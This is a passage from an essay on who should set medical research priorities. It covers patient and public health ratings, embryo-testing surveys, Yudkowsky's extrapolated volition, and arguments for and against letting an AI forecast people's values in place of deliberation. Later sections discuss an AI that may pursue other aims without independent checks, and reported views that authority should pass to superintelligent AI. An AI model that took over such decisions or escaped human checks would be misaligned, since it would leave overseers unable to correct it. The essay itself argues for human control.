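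The same analysis offers some support for Every Cure's standard, which was the judgement of three professionals. When people marked a scale, professionals and proxies such as relatives (the analysis combines them) gave ratings closer to those of patients than the general public did. This is hard to reconcile with the emergency staff's pessimism about quadriplegia. Emergency staff may be pessimistic because they see people at the worst moment of an injury and seldom meet them five years later.

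The gap also depends on how severe the illness is. *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* compares how patients and the public rated four descriptions of Crohn's, a bowel disease. The two groups gave the mild states almost identical scores, but patients rated the two severe states 0.73 and 0.69, while the public rated them 0.65 and 0.59. If this pattern is general, public ratings exaggerate the difference between mild and severe illness, and a system that uses them will favour treatments for severe illness more than patients would.

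The public may make the opposite mistake about mental illness. Karimi, Brazier and Paisley (2017), in *Are preferences over health states informed?*, asked 62 people in and around Sheffield how various health problems would affect aspects of their lives such as independence, relationships and enjoyment. They compared the answers with reports from a large international survey, mostly of patients. The public underestimated how much anxiety and depression, compared with physical problems, spoil enjoyment and relationships. This was a pilot with volunteers, and it compared only how the two groups ranked six health states. But *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* also cites evidence that people who have had mental health problems rate them as worse than other people do. A ranking based on public opinion might therefore give too much priority to physical disability and too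 little to anxiety, the kind of problem that autistic adults in Scotland most wanted researchers to study.

### Three explanations for the gap

Outsiders may misjudge what life with a condition is like, in which case a ranking should use patients' scores. Or patients may have adapted by lowering their hopes, and then they could give a high score despite a loss that a treatment would repair. Or outsiders and patients may be answering different questions, so that neither group is wrong and an average of their answers means very little.

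There is good evidence that people without a disease misjudge what life with it is like. In *Mind the gap*, Peeters (2011) asked patients with rheumatoid arthritis to name what had mattered to them in the past week, and asked members of the public to do the same while imagining that they had the disease. The public concentrated on things that arthritis would spoil, while the patients mentioned the bad parts but also the rest of their lives. Psychologists call the public's mistake a focusing illusion. Giving people fuller descriptions of the disease made little difference. Second-hand experience seemed to help more, since patients' partners gave ratings between those of patients and the public.

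Peeters points out that a person who imagines arthritis and thinks "I couldn't play football" may be forgetting everything else in life, or may not foresee that they could come to enjoy watching football instead. *Decision-making strategies* reports that the gap shrinks when researchers get healthy people to think about how they would adapt. But Peeters reports that a follow-up using the time trade-off and the standard gamble found no such effect.

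To find out whether patients adapt, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Peeters describes a study by Lucas that used two national panels, one German and one British, which had questioned people every year since before they became disabled. Lucas found that people with a major disability were as dissatisfied with life seven years later as in the first year. Oswald and Powdthavee (2007), in *Does Happiness Adapt?*, also used data collected over time and found considerable recovery, between about 30% and 50% depending on the severity of the disability:

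adaptation = wellbeing regained ÷ wellbeing lost at first

If someone's satisfaction fell from 5 to 4 on a seven-point scale, adaptation of 30% to 50% would raise it to between 4.3 and 4.5. Recovery also varies between groups with the same kind of injury. *Life Satisfaction After Burn Injury* describes one group of burn survivors that regained its earlier satisfaction within 18 months and another that still had not after 20 years.

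So the strong version of the paradox, that disability leaves people as happy as they were before, is wrong for many people who become disabled. This doesn't refute the mere-difference view, because a satisfaction score can't separate the injury from the way other people respond to it. Someone who loses the use of their legs at 40 may also lose a job, an income and the use of an upstairs bedroom. These studies also don't cover people born with a condition. According to *Disability, discrimination and death*, children with cerebral palsy report about as much satisfaction with life as other children, so a high rating doesn't always come from getting used to a loss.

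Some kinds of adaptation are better than others. *Whom should we ask?*, a review of the arguments about whose ratings to use, includes the cases of a former cyclist with paraplegia who takes up wheelchair aerobics and a "happy slave" whose contentment doesn't make slavery good. Hardly anyone would dismiss the cyclist's satisfaction as a mistake or treat it as a reason not to research paraplegia. Yet the cyclist and a person who had given up hope might report the same score.

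Peeters has some evidence that patients don't just lower their standards. People with recent spinal cord injuries rated their own health three times, along with the same hypothetical health state each time. With the time trade-off, their ratings of their own health rose by more than their growing independence could explain. Their ratings of the hypothetical state didn't change, though these should have risen too if the patients had come to expect less from life in general. The result depends on the method. When patients marked a scale instead, their ratings of their own health didn't rise beyond what independence explained.

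Patients also misjudge their own futures, usually by being too hopeful. In *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?*, people with spinal cord injuries expected their health to improve by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. It improved by 0.06, which could be due to chance. Anyone who defers to affected people therefore has to decide how long someone should have lived with a condition before their rating counts.

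The third explanation has some support too. The gap is large when patients rate their own health and small when both groups read the same description, as one would expect if "your life with arthritis" and "a life with arthritis" were different questions. *A Matter of Taste?*, a study of people with motor neurone disease who use feeding tubes, argues that when people talk about their quality of life, they list the good things they still have. They treat the disability as a given rather than weighing it against those good things, as Albrecht and Devlieger supposed they did. Measurement methods may also explain part of the gap, and Krabbe, Tromp and colleagues (2011), in *Are patients' judgments of health status really different from the general population?*, suspect that they produce most of the differences. But *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* cites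 research suggesting that the main reason for the gap can't be that patients use the scale in their own way.

Outsiders seem to misjudge life with a condition, and patients seem to adapt partly to it. The evidence that patients have merely lowered their standards is weak, so there is good reason to trust them about what living with their condition is like. The loss people feel when they acquire a condition still matters, which is another argument for separate entries for deafness from birth and deafness at 65.

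The evidence suggests that a common objection to asking patients, that they have an interest in the result, is mostly misplaced for quality scores. A patient who wanted more money for research on their disease would have reason to rate life with it as terrible, but patients tend to do the opposite.

### What the public thinks of its own ratings

Powell, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothetical versus experienced health state valuation*, held six focus groups with 30 members of the British public. Most participants found it hard to imagine health problems they had never had. They were surprised to learn that health services rely on such guesses, and one compared it to asking people who don't own a Porsche what it is like to drive one. Many wanted to give priority to patients' views, though some thought the public should still have a say.

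This is awkward for anyone who supports aggregation on the grounds that it respects what people want. If most people would rather leave these ratings to patients, aggregating their preferences means deferring to patients. But thirty people can't show what most of the public wants, and the researchers had just told these participants that the public misjudges illness.

One participant proposed giving the public half the weight, patients a quarter, and carers or relatives a quarter. In the example of the three programmes, the relatives' scores would decide the result, although the compromise sounds fair to everyone. The public scores the cure for deafness 7 and support 3, while affected people score them 2 and 8. If relatives agreed with the affected people, support would win by 5.5 to 4.5. If the relatives were hearing parents and gave the cure 9 and support 3, the cure would win by 6.25 to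 4.25.

### Testing embryos and choosing between them

For embryo testing, the public's opinions also matter because members of the public become prospective parents. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues (2026), in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, studied 1,467 Americans and 623 people in China. They separated whether people want genetic information about embryos from what people do with it. According to the University of Oxford's *People say they would not want to test embryos*, 735 of the Americans said whether they would test for each of four attributes. The other 732 saw information about pairs of embryos and had to choose one from each pair. The last column shows how much less likely this second group was to choose an embryo if it had an above-average chance of the attribute instead of an average one.

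| Attribute | Willing to test for it | Less likely to choose the embryo |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Vision impairment | 55% | 19 points |

On average, people were more willing to test for the two medical conditions (67%) than for the two other traits (about 61%). But when they chose between embryos, they gave the other traits slightly more weight, with an average gap of 34 points, compared with 29.5 for the medical conditions. The Chinese results had the same pattern, with slightly larger gaps. The journal accepted the study plan before the researchers collected any data, so they couldn't adjust their hypotheses to fit the results.

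Edmond Awad, who led the study, says that people are uneasy about asking for this information "but they act on it once it is in front of them". The study doesn't quite show this, because different people answered the two questions. In a choice between two embryos that differed only in their risk of low IQ, a gap of 32 points would appear if 32% of people always avoided the riskier one and everyone else picked at random. Since 65% were willing to test for low IQ, that 32% could all be people who would test, and the study doesn't show what the other 35% would do with the information.

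Savulescu, the study's senior author, concludes that policy should focus on a trait's effect on the child's life, not on whether the trait is medical. This matches procreative beneficence, but the choices don't show that people reason this way. Parents might avoid an embryo with a raised chance of antisocial behaviour for their own sake, or for the sake of people the child might hurt. Vision impairment, the only one of the four traits usually called a disability, mattered least to people's choices. A system that inferred disability weights from these choices would give blindness a lower weight than a low IQ, and those weights would rest on assumptions about people's reasons.

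The choices were hypothetical, and all four attributes appeared in the same format, as if embryo tests could predict behaviour as accurately as heart disease.

### How much the wording changes the answer

Awad and colleagues found that 61% of people were open to testing for non-medical traits, more than earlier surveys suggested. They note that the wording may explain much of the difference, because they asked about avoiding low IQ and antisocial behaviour, whereas earlier researchers asked about selecting for high IQ and prosocial behaviour.

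In one of the earlier surveys, *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024) questioned more than 1,400 Americans and found that 72% approved of polygenic embryo screening in general. For choosing embryos, 77% approved of using it to avoid physical illness and 72% to avoid psychiatric illness, but only 36% approved of using it for behavioural traits and 30% for physical traits. Approval was higher in every category when the purpose was to prepare for a child rather than to choose an embryo.

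Furrer and colleagues used a separate group of 192 people to test how firm this approval was. Half rated 13 possible concerns at the start of the survey, and the other half rated them at the end. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals mixed public opinion on polygenic embryo screening for IVF* (2024) lists the concerns, which include inaccurate predictions, eugenics, stigma, unequal access and pressure to use the tests.

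| | Concerns last | Concerns first |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 71% | 43% |
| Unsure | 19% | 43% |
| Disapprove | 10% | 14% |

Approval was 28 points lower in the half that read the list of concerns first, mostly because more people were unsure. With fewer than 100 people in each half, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 41 points. Both halves were about equally worried when they rated the concerns, so reading the list first doesn't seem to have made people more worried. It probably reminded them of worries they would have agreed with anyway. Nobody saw a matching list of benefits, which might have raised approval.

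*Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (Meyer, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports the first survey to measure whether Americans would use polygenic embryo screening themselves, rather than merely allow it. The survey took place in January 2022 and included 6,823 people. Of those asked about embryo screening, 58% had no moral objection to it. They were also asked to imagine that they were already having IVF and that a free, safe test could raise their child's chance of attending a top-100 college from 3% to 5%. On average, they put their likelihood of using the test at 43%, and 38% said they were more likely than not to use it. The average likelihood was five points higher among people who read that nine in ten parents used the test than among people who read that one in ten did.

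The three surveys give very different impressions of how many people want to select for intelligence.

| Survey | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Whether they would probably use a test to improve a child's college chances | 38% |
| Furrer and colleagues | Whether they approve of screening embryos for intelligence | 37%, with another 23% unsure |
| Awad and colleagues | Whether they would test embryos for low IQ | 65% |

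Using a test is different from approving of one, and opinion may have changed between the surveys. Even so, anyone who based a ranking on these answers could support almost any conclusion by choosing the question, much as a few added words raised the disability weight for deafness. The review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* warns that high approval may reflect people's first impressions rather than their considered judgements.

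Opinions also change over time. Meyer and colleagues recall that most Americans objected to IVF itself in a 1969 poll. In 1978, a month after the birth of the first IVF baby, more than 60% supported it. A system that fixed its priorities based on the 1969 poll would have been out of date within ten years. Both aggregating opinions and deferring to prospective parents have this problem, since prospective parents are exposed to the same wording and the same social pressure.

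Parents' choices are also poor evidence of how they rate a life. In *Women's experiences with non-invasive prenatal testing in Switzerland*, women described people with Down syndrome as warm, sociable and happy, but many were wary of the care such a child would need and worried about what would happen once the parents were old or dead. If a woman ended a pregnancy for these reasons, a system would be wrong to treat her decision as a low rating of life with Down syndrome. Her decision is better evidence of a need for research on lifelong care.

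### Studies that would settle more

The most useful study of disability would survey a large group of people before any of them acquired a condition, and again after some had. Lucas had satisfaction ratings from both times, but a new study should also ask people in advance how good they think their lives would be with, say, severe hearing loss. Those who later developed it could then answer the same question about their actual lives. Each time, everyone would also rate the same description of hearing loss and report concrete facts, such as how often they saw friends.

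If people had misjudged the condition, those who lost their hearing would find life better than they had predicted, and it would in fact be better. If they had instead lowered their hopes after losing their hearing, their satisfaction would recover even though they still saw fewer friends and did less of what they had once valued. If the two groups had only been answering different questions, most of the gap should disappear once both answered the same one.

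Such a study would have to be enormous. In the larger of the two panels Lucas used, 679 of 39,987 people (about 1.7%) acquired a long-term disability, and only some of them would have had any particular condition. Researchers would need fewer participants if they recruited people who already know they are likely to lose their hearing or sight, though those people will have thought about that loss more than most.

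No study can question people before they are born deaf or with Down syndrome. For Down syndrome, researchers could at least draw their sample from a national registry like Denmark's instead of mailing lists, and use methods that work for people with little speech. For deafness, they could make the comparison in the other direction, by asking adults who have been deaf from birth to rate their lives before gene therapy for OTOF variants and again some years after it. Only people who wanted to hear would take part, so the results wouldn't cover Deaf people who refuse the treatment.

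A better study of embryo testing would ask the same people both of Awad's questions, in random order, to see whether those who decline a test would still use its results. Half could see a balanced list of benefits and concerns, and everyone could answer again a month later. The best participants would be couples in IVF clinics who have real embryos and are shown honest error margins for the scores, since only they would have to live with the consequences.

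## Whether predicting people's values would be enough

A couple may answer the same question differently a month later. If an AI could predict both answers exactly, and do the same for everyone in the world, a funder would know what people want from research without running a survey and could let the AI set the agenda.

### The case for letting the forecast decide

Most people affected by research currently have no say in it. Three professionals supplied the standard for Every Cure's index, and officials choose the Genesis Mission's challenges. Larroulet Philippi (2019), in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem*, mentions the common criticism that biomedical research overemphasizes treatments for well-off patients. A forecast of people's values could count those who will never sit on a committee, and it only has to do better than the present arrangements, which are far from an ideal democracy.

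Delay also causes deaths. In the invented example, 100 children a year are born with the fatal infant disease. The AI could make the disease the top priority on the first day. If a citizens' panel takes two years to do so, and the cure therefore arrives two years later, about 200 more children die.

A good enough AI could also work out what people would want if they knew more, which surveys can't do. In 1969, when most Americans still objected to IVF, a funder might have learned from such an AI that the objection would fade.

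No system can do this yet. King thinks human scientists are still better at identifying questions that are important and not merely tractable. But if the only objection is that today's AI isn't good enough, that objection will disappear as the systems improve.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the safety of future AI at the Singularity Institute, developed the fullest version of this idea. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he asks what goal people should give a superintelligence that could reshape the world. Ranking research is a much smaller task, but it raises the same problem of acting for people who disagree.

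Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition, what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Yudkowsky then extends this from one missing fact to everything that might change a person's mind. He says the AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people we want to be, and had grown up together for longer.

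That is the "extrapolated" part. "Coherent" means that the AI acts where these improved wishes agree. Yudkowsky names three things that should make it hesitate:

- **Spread:** the AI can't predict what the person would want. A deaf teenager might be equally likely to grow up wanting a cure or not.
- **Muddle:** the person's wishes contradict each other. Someone might regret having a treatment and also regret refusing it.
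- **Distance:** the extrapolated wish is hard to explain to the person as they are now. The AI might predict that an autistic woman who opposes genetic research would support it after years of study, for reasons she can't follow today.

### When informed people still disagree

More knowledge would probably remove part of the dispute about deafness, since people without a condition tend to misjudge life with it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect knowledge to remove every moral disagreement, and he wouldn't settle the rest by majority vote. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%. He gives no formula, but if the AI multiplied the number of people by the strength of their preference, the 10% would have to care six times as much to balance the 60%. If one person in 500 is deaf, deaf people would have to care 300 times as much.

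The rules also make it easier to block an action than to start one, and the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring about a specific result. It would therefore fund work on the fatal infant disease, and probably on anxiety in autistic people. A cure for deafness or a prenatal test for autism might never get enough agreement. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut down safely.

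This caution is sensible in a machine that could remake the world, but no way of dividing a research budget is neutral. If the AI leaves the dispute about deafness open, the money goes to other projects, which gives people who oppose a cure most of what they want and does nothing for a man who went deaf at 65.

Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules two days after writing them, because they might make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. He came to see the extrapolation as a way to ask humanity what system it wants, and the rules about agreement as suggestions for a later stage. So the theory leaves the choice between aggregation, deference and pluralism to the extrapolated people, who may disagree about this choice too.

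Yudkowsky mentions autism when he asks why the AI shouldn't just follow each individual's wishes separately. He worries that the extrapolated wishes of infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease might not include being "rescued" as the other 95% would define it. He writes that following individual wishes too literally might turn infants into "autistic super-infants". He would let the majority's extrapolated wishes decide, though he admits that later generations may condemn him for it. Many autistic people would object that the example treats autism as a failure to become fully human. If the 95% decide what counts as rescue, they settle much of the dispute about autism before the AI forecasts anything.

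Yudkowsky is much stricter about humans who claim to know what others really want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, but a health department with a ranking system is much more like the politician. It shouldn't tell autistic adults that they would want research into causes if only they understood it better.

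### Why a forecast is not an election

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume an AI that could understand human values perfectly and is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers. They still think people should choose which questions science pursues.

Their main reason is that people form their values partly by deliberating with one another, so there is no finished set of values for the AI to read off. They compare this with democracy. If an AI could forecast elections without ever being wrong, a country would still have to hold them, because citizens give the result its authority by deliberating and voting. (Heidari discloses that Anthropic's model Claude drafted the wording of this analogy from points she supplied. She then edited it, which is roughly the division of labour the paper recommends.)

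A forecast of people's values would leave out the process by which they change their minds. If an AI had predicted in 1969 that Americans would come to approve of IVF, a funder who backed it for that reason would still have been acting against what most Americans then thought. An AI might also have predicted the decision to stop classifying homosexuality as a disorder, but gay activists still had to confront psychiatrists, and those psychiatrists had to answer for their diagnoses.

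Heidari and Mohseni also want a check that doesn't depend on the system being checked. They assume the AI is competent but assume nothing about its aims, so it could be excellent at science and still pursue something other than what people want. If the same system forecasts people's values, proposes the agenda and judges whether the two match, nobody else can catch its mistakes.

### Kitcher's well-ordered science

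For the claim that people settle what matters by deliberating, Heidari and Mohseni draw on the philosopher Philip Kitcher. As Jung, Kaiser and Seide explain, Kitcher calls science "well-ordered" when an ideal conversation, "embodying all human points of view", would endorse its choice of problems. Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility* describes the imagined process:

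1. People with different preferences learn about the possible research and about each other's needs, and revise what they want.
2. They agree on the problems they would like to address and how much each one matters.
3. Impartial experts estimate the chances of success.
4. A disinterested arbitrator draws up several possible agendas.
5. The participants vote for the agenda that best reflects the community's wishes.

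Unlike the members of any real committee, the participants represent everyone research affects, in every country, including people not yet born. They also understand all the main lines of research and want to help one another get what they eventually come to want.

Larroulet Philippi distinguishes an ideal procedure, such as an election, where the right result is whatever the vote produces, from an ideal answer, where only the result matters. Kitcher's ideal for research agendas is an ideal answer. He thought that imitating his ideal conversation across a whole population would probably be a terrible idea, because real people are imperfect and the process would cost too much. The challenge, in his words, is "to find institutions that generate roughly the right results".

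An AI that forecast the ideal conversation perfectly would be such an institution. So Kitcher's account supports the view that affected people's needs should determine the agenda, but it does little to help Heidari and Mohseni show that those people must actually meet. For that, they have to rely on the election analogy and the need for an independent check.

Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can know what the ideal participants would decide. Kitcher thinks he knows one answer, the fair-share principle, and Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, propose reforms to bring research closer to it. Leaving aside how likely research is to succeed,

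share of research for a disease = suffering it causes ÷ suffering caused by all diseases

In a small example, DALYs stand in for suffering, and the infant disease and deafness are the only two conditions. If deafness has a disability weight of 0.2, it gets 67% of the research and the infant disease gets 33%. If the weight is 0.05, the shares are reversed. The principle therefore can't settle the dispute about deafness, because applying it requires the disputed weight.

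The participants might also choose a different principle. Larroulet Philippi suggests they could favour the worst off, put equal effort into each disease, or spend more on the difficult diseases so that all patients get equal results. Wang (2025) adds in *On the unfairness of the fair-share principle for health research* that estimates of disease burden leave out the social causes of ill health, so the fair-share principle neglects public health research. A perfect AI might predict which principle the participants would choose if their conversation has only one possible outcome.

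### What Heidari and Mohseni concede

They welcome AI systems that combine people's preferences and propose research agendas, which they agree could make research more responsive to the people it affects. They admit that scientists and funders now choose most research questions with little input from those people, but see this as a reason to include more people in the deliberation, not to replace it. They also accept that full deliberation is demanding. Legislatures save it for important decisions, and funders could do the same and delegate many routine choices.

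Heidari and Mohseni say that people who use an AI's proposals should set the standards for judging them, give reasons for the ones they adopt, have real power to reject the others, and disclose whenever they overrule the AI. A named researcher should also be accountable for each research question pursued, because nobody can tell whether a person truly chose a question that an AI had ranked first.

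It is hard to tell which choices are routine. Every Cure's model produced far too many scores for a named person to defend each one. A single score for deafness looks as routine as one for the common wart, but assigning it means taking a side in a dispute about deaf people's lives. A better rule would be to delegate the scores that nobody contests and have people decide the rest. That would require a way for affected people to object to a score.

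Urgency can justify speed under Heidari and Mohseni's framework. Doctors may already use a treatment that works in trials before anyone understands why, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. In exceptional cases, researchers may also leave the investigation and its interpretation entirely to AI, though people must still choose the goal. The affected groups or their representatives must agree democratically to this use of AI, the researchers must disclose it, and explaining the results afterwards must get priority.

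This answers much of the argument from delay. A funder doesn't need two years of meetings to decide that a disease that kills infants deserves research, so it could start that work at once and deliberate about deafness and autism in the meantime. Some people would still lose something by waiting, such as parents who hope for a treatment while their child is young.

### Who gets left out, and who notices mistakes

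Heidari and Mohseni acknowledge that human judgement can be slow, biased or captured by narrow interests. A wealthy patients' charity can send well-prepared speakers to every meeting, while a person who works nights can't attend any. A panel that reads long briefings and debates them over several weekends would also exclude many people with intellectual disabilities. Plain materials, more time and a trusted supporter would help some of them take part. Others, including some people with profound autism, would need a relative to speak for them.

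The AI could include these people in its forecast directly, perhaps by learning from what calms or distresses them. This is one of the best arguments for using the AI, because deliberation may never include them on equal terms. But a wrong forecast would also be hardest to correct for them, since they can't read it and say it is mistaken.

People trust election forecasters who have been right before, and they know who was right because the votes are counted. If forecasts replaced elections, nobody could tell when a forecast was wrong. A forecast of what people *would* want if they knew more can never be checked against a vote, because those better-informed people don't exist.

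A wrong prediction could also lead to evidence that seems to support it. If an AI wrongly predicted that deaf people don't care much about captioning, and laboratories stopped working on it, few people would ask for a product they had never seen. A later survey might then seem to confirm the prediction.

The best use of the forecast is probably to challenge whoever sets the agenda now. If an AI predicted that autistic people would put research on anxiety first once they had considered the options, and an agency put research on the causes of autism first, the agency should have to explain the difference. Autistic people should also be able to reject the prediction. This would keep much of the benefit of accurate forecasting without requiring anyone to follow a mistaken forecast.

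### The argument among AI leaders in November 2026

The heads of AI companies also disagreed, at least in public, about how much authority to hand over to AI. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report of 25 November, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, who said that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

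Mills also collected Amodei's earlier remarks. In February 2026 he said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn" them over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to humans. But he has said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

His rivals spoke against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far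 it exceeds people. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks much of the industry silently expects machines to take over. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

Amodei answered Axios the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become more efficient or secure. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and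 Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks.

All these companies sell AI that takes over more and more human work, so each has a commercial reason to sound reassuring. Castro observes that their stated positions are also similar. They all reject government by AI, but it is harder to say at what point AI's work counts as governing.

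Choosing a research agenda falls between Amodei's two categories. Designing a cancer drug is a task, but somebody has already decided that cancer should be treated. Ranking diseases also looks like a task, but the ranking influences whose problems researchers work on. For disputed conditions, ranking seems close enough to governing that Amodei's principle of legitimacy should apply. His prediction about AI leading research groups is harder to fit with that principle, because the head of a lab usually decides what to study.

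### Testing a forecast against a panel

Researchers could test part of this now. They would recruit a citizens' panel, ask each member to rank a list of research projects, and give an AI those rankings and the panel's briefing materials. The AI would predict the panel's final top ten, and the researchers would keep the prediction sealed until the panel had finished deliberating. A second panel would work separately with the same materials. The James Lind Alliance's exercises would be a convenient place to start because they already include a survey and a discussion.

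The invented results in the table show how many of the ten topics each pair of lists might have in common.

| First panel, before and after | The two panels' final lists | Forecast and first panel's final list | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8 | The forecast is about as good as holding another panel |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | The forecast is no better than the survey taken beforehand |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | Deliberation has no stable result, so there is little to forecast |

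The third result would be bad for both sides. If what people would decide depends on who happens to be on the panel, an AI can't discover it, and a panel's decision would depend a lot on chance.

The researchers should run some panels that include people with intellectual disabilities and their supporters, and some that don't. If the final lists differed, the panels that left these people out would have missed something, and so would any AI tested only against those panels. The researchers should also record affected people's and relatives' rankings separately, because a forecast could closely match the combined list and still get autistic adults' rankings wrong.

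Even a perfect match would not refute Heidari and Mohseni's main argument, which already assumes that the AI predicts correctly. But the researchers could show the panel members the matching forecast and ask whether they would have accepted it without meeting. If most said yes, a funder would have some reason to skip the meeting next time. If they said no, even though the forecast was identical to their own list, they would be agreeing with Heidari and Mohseni that a decision has to be theirs as well as correct.
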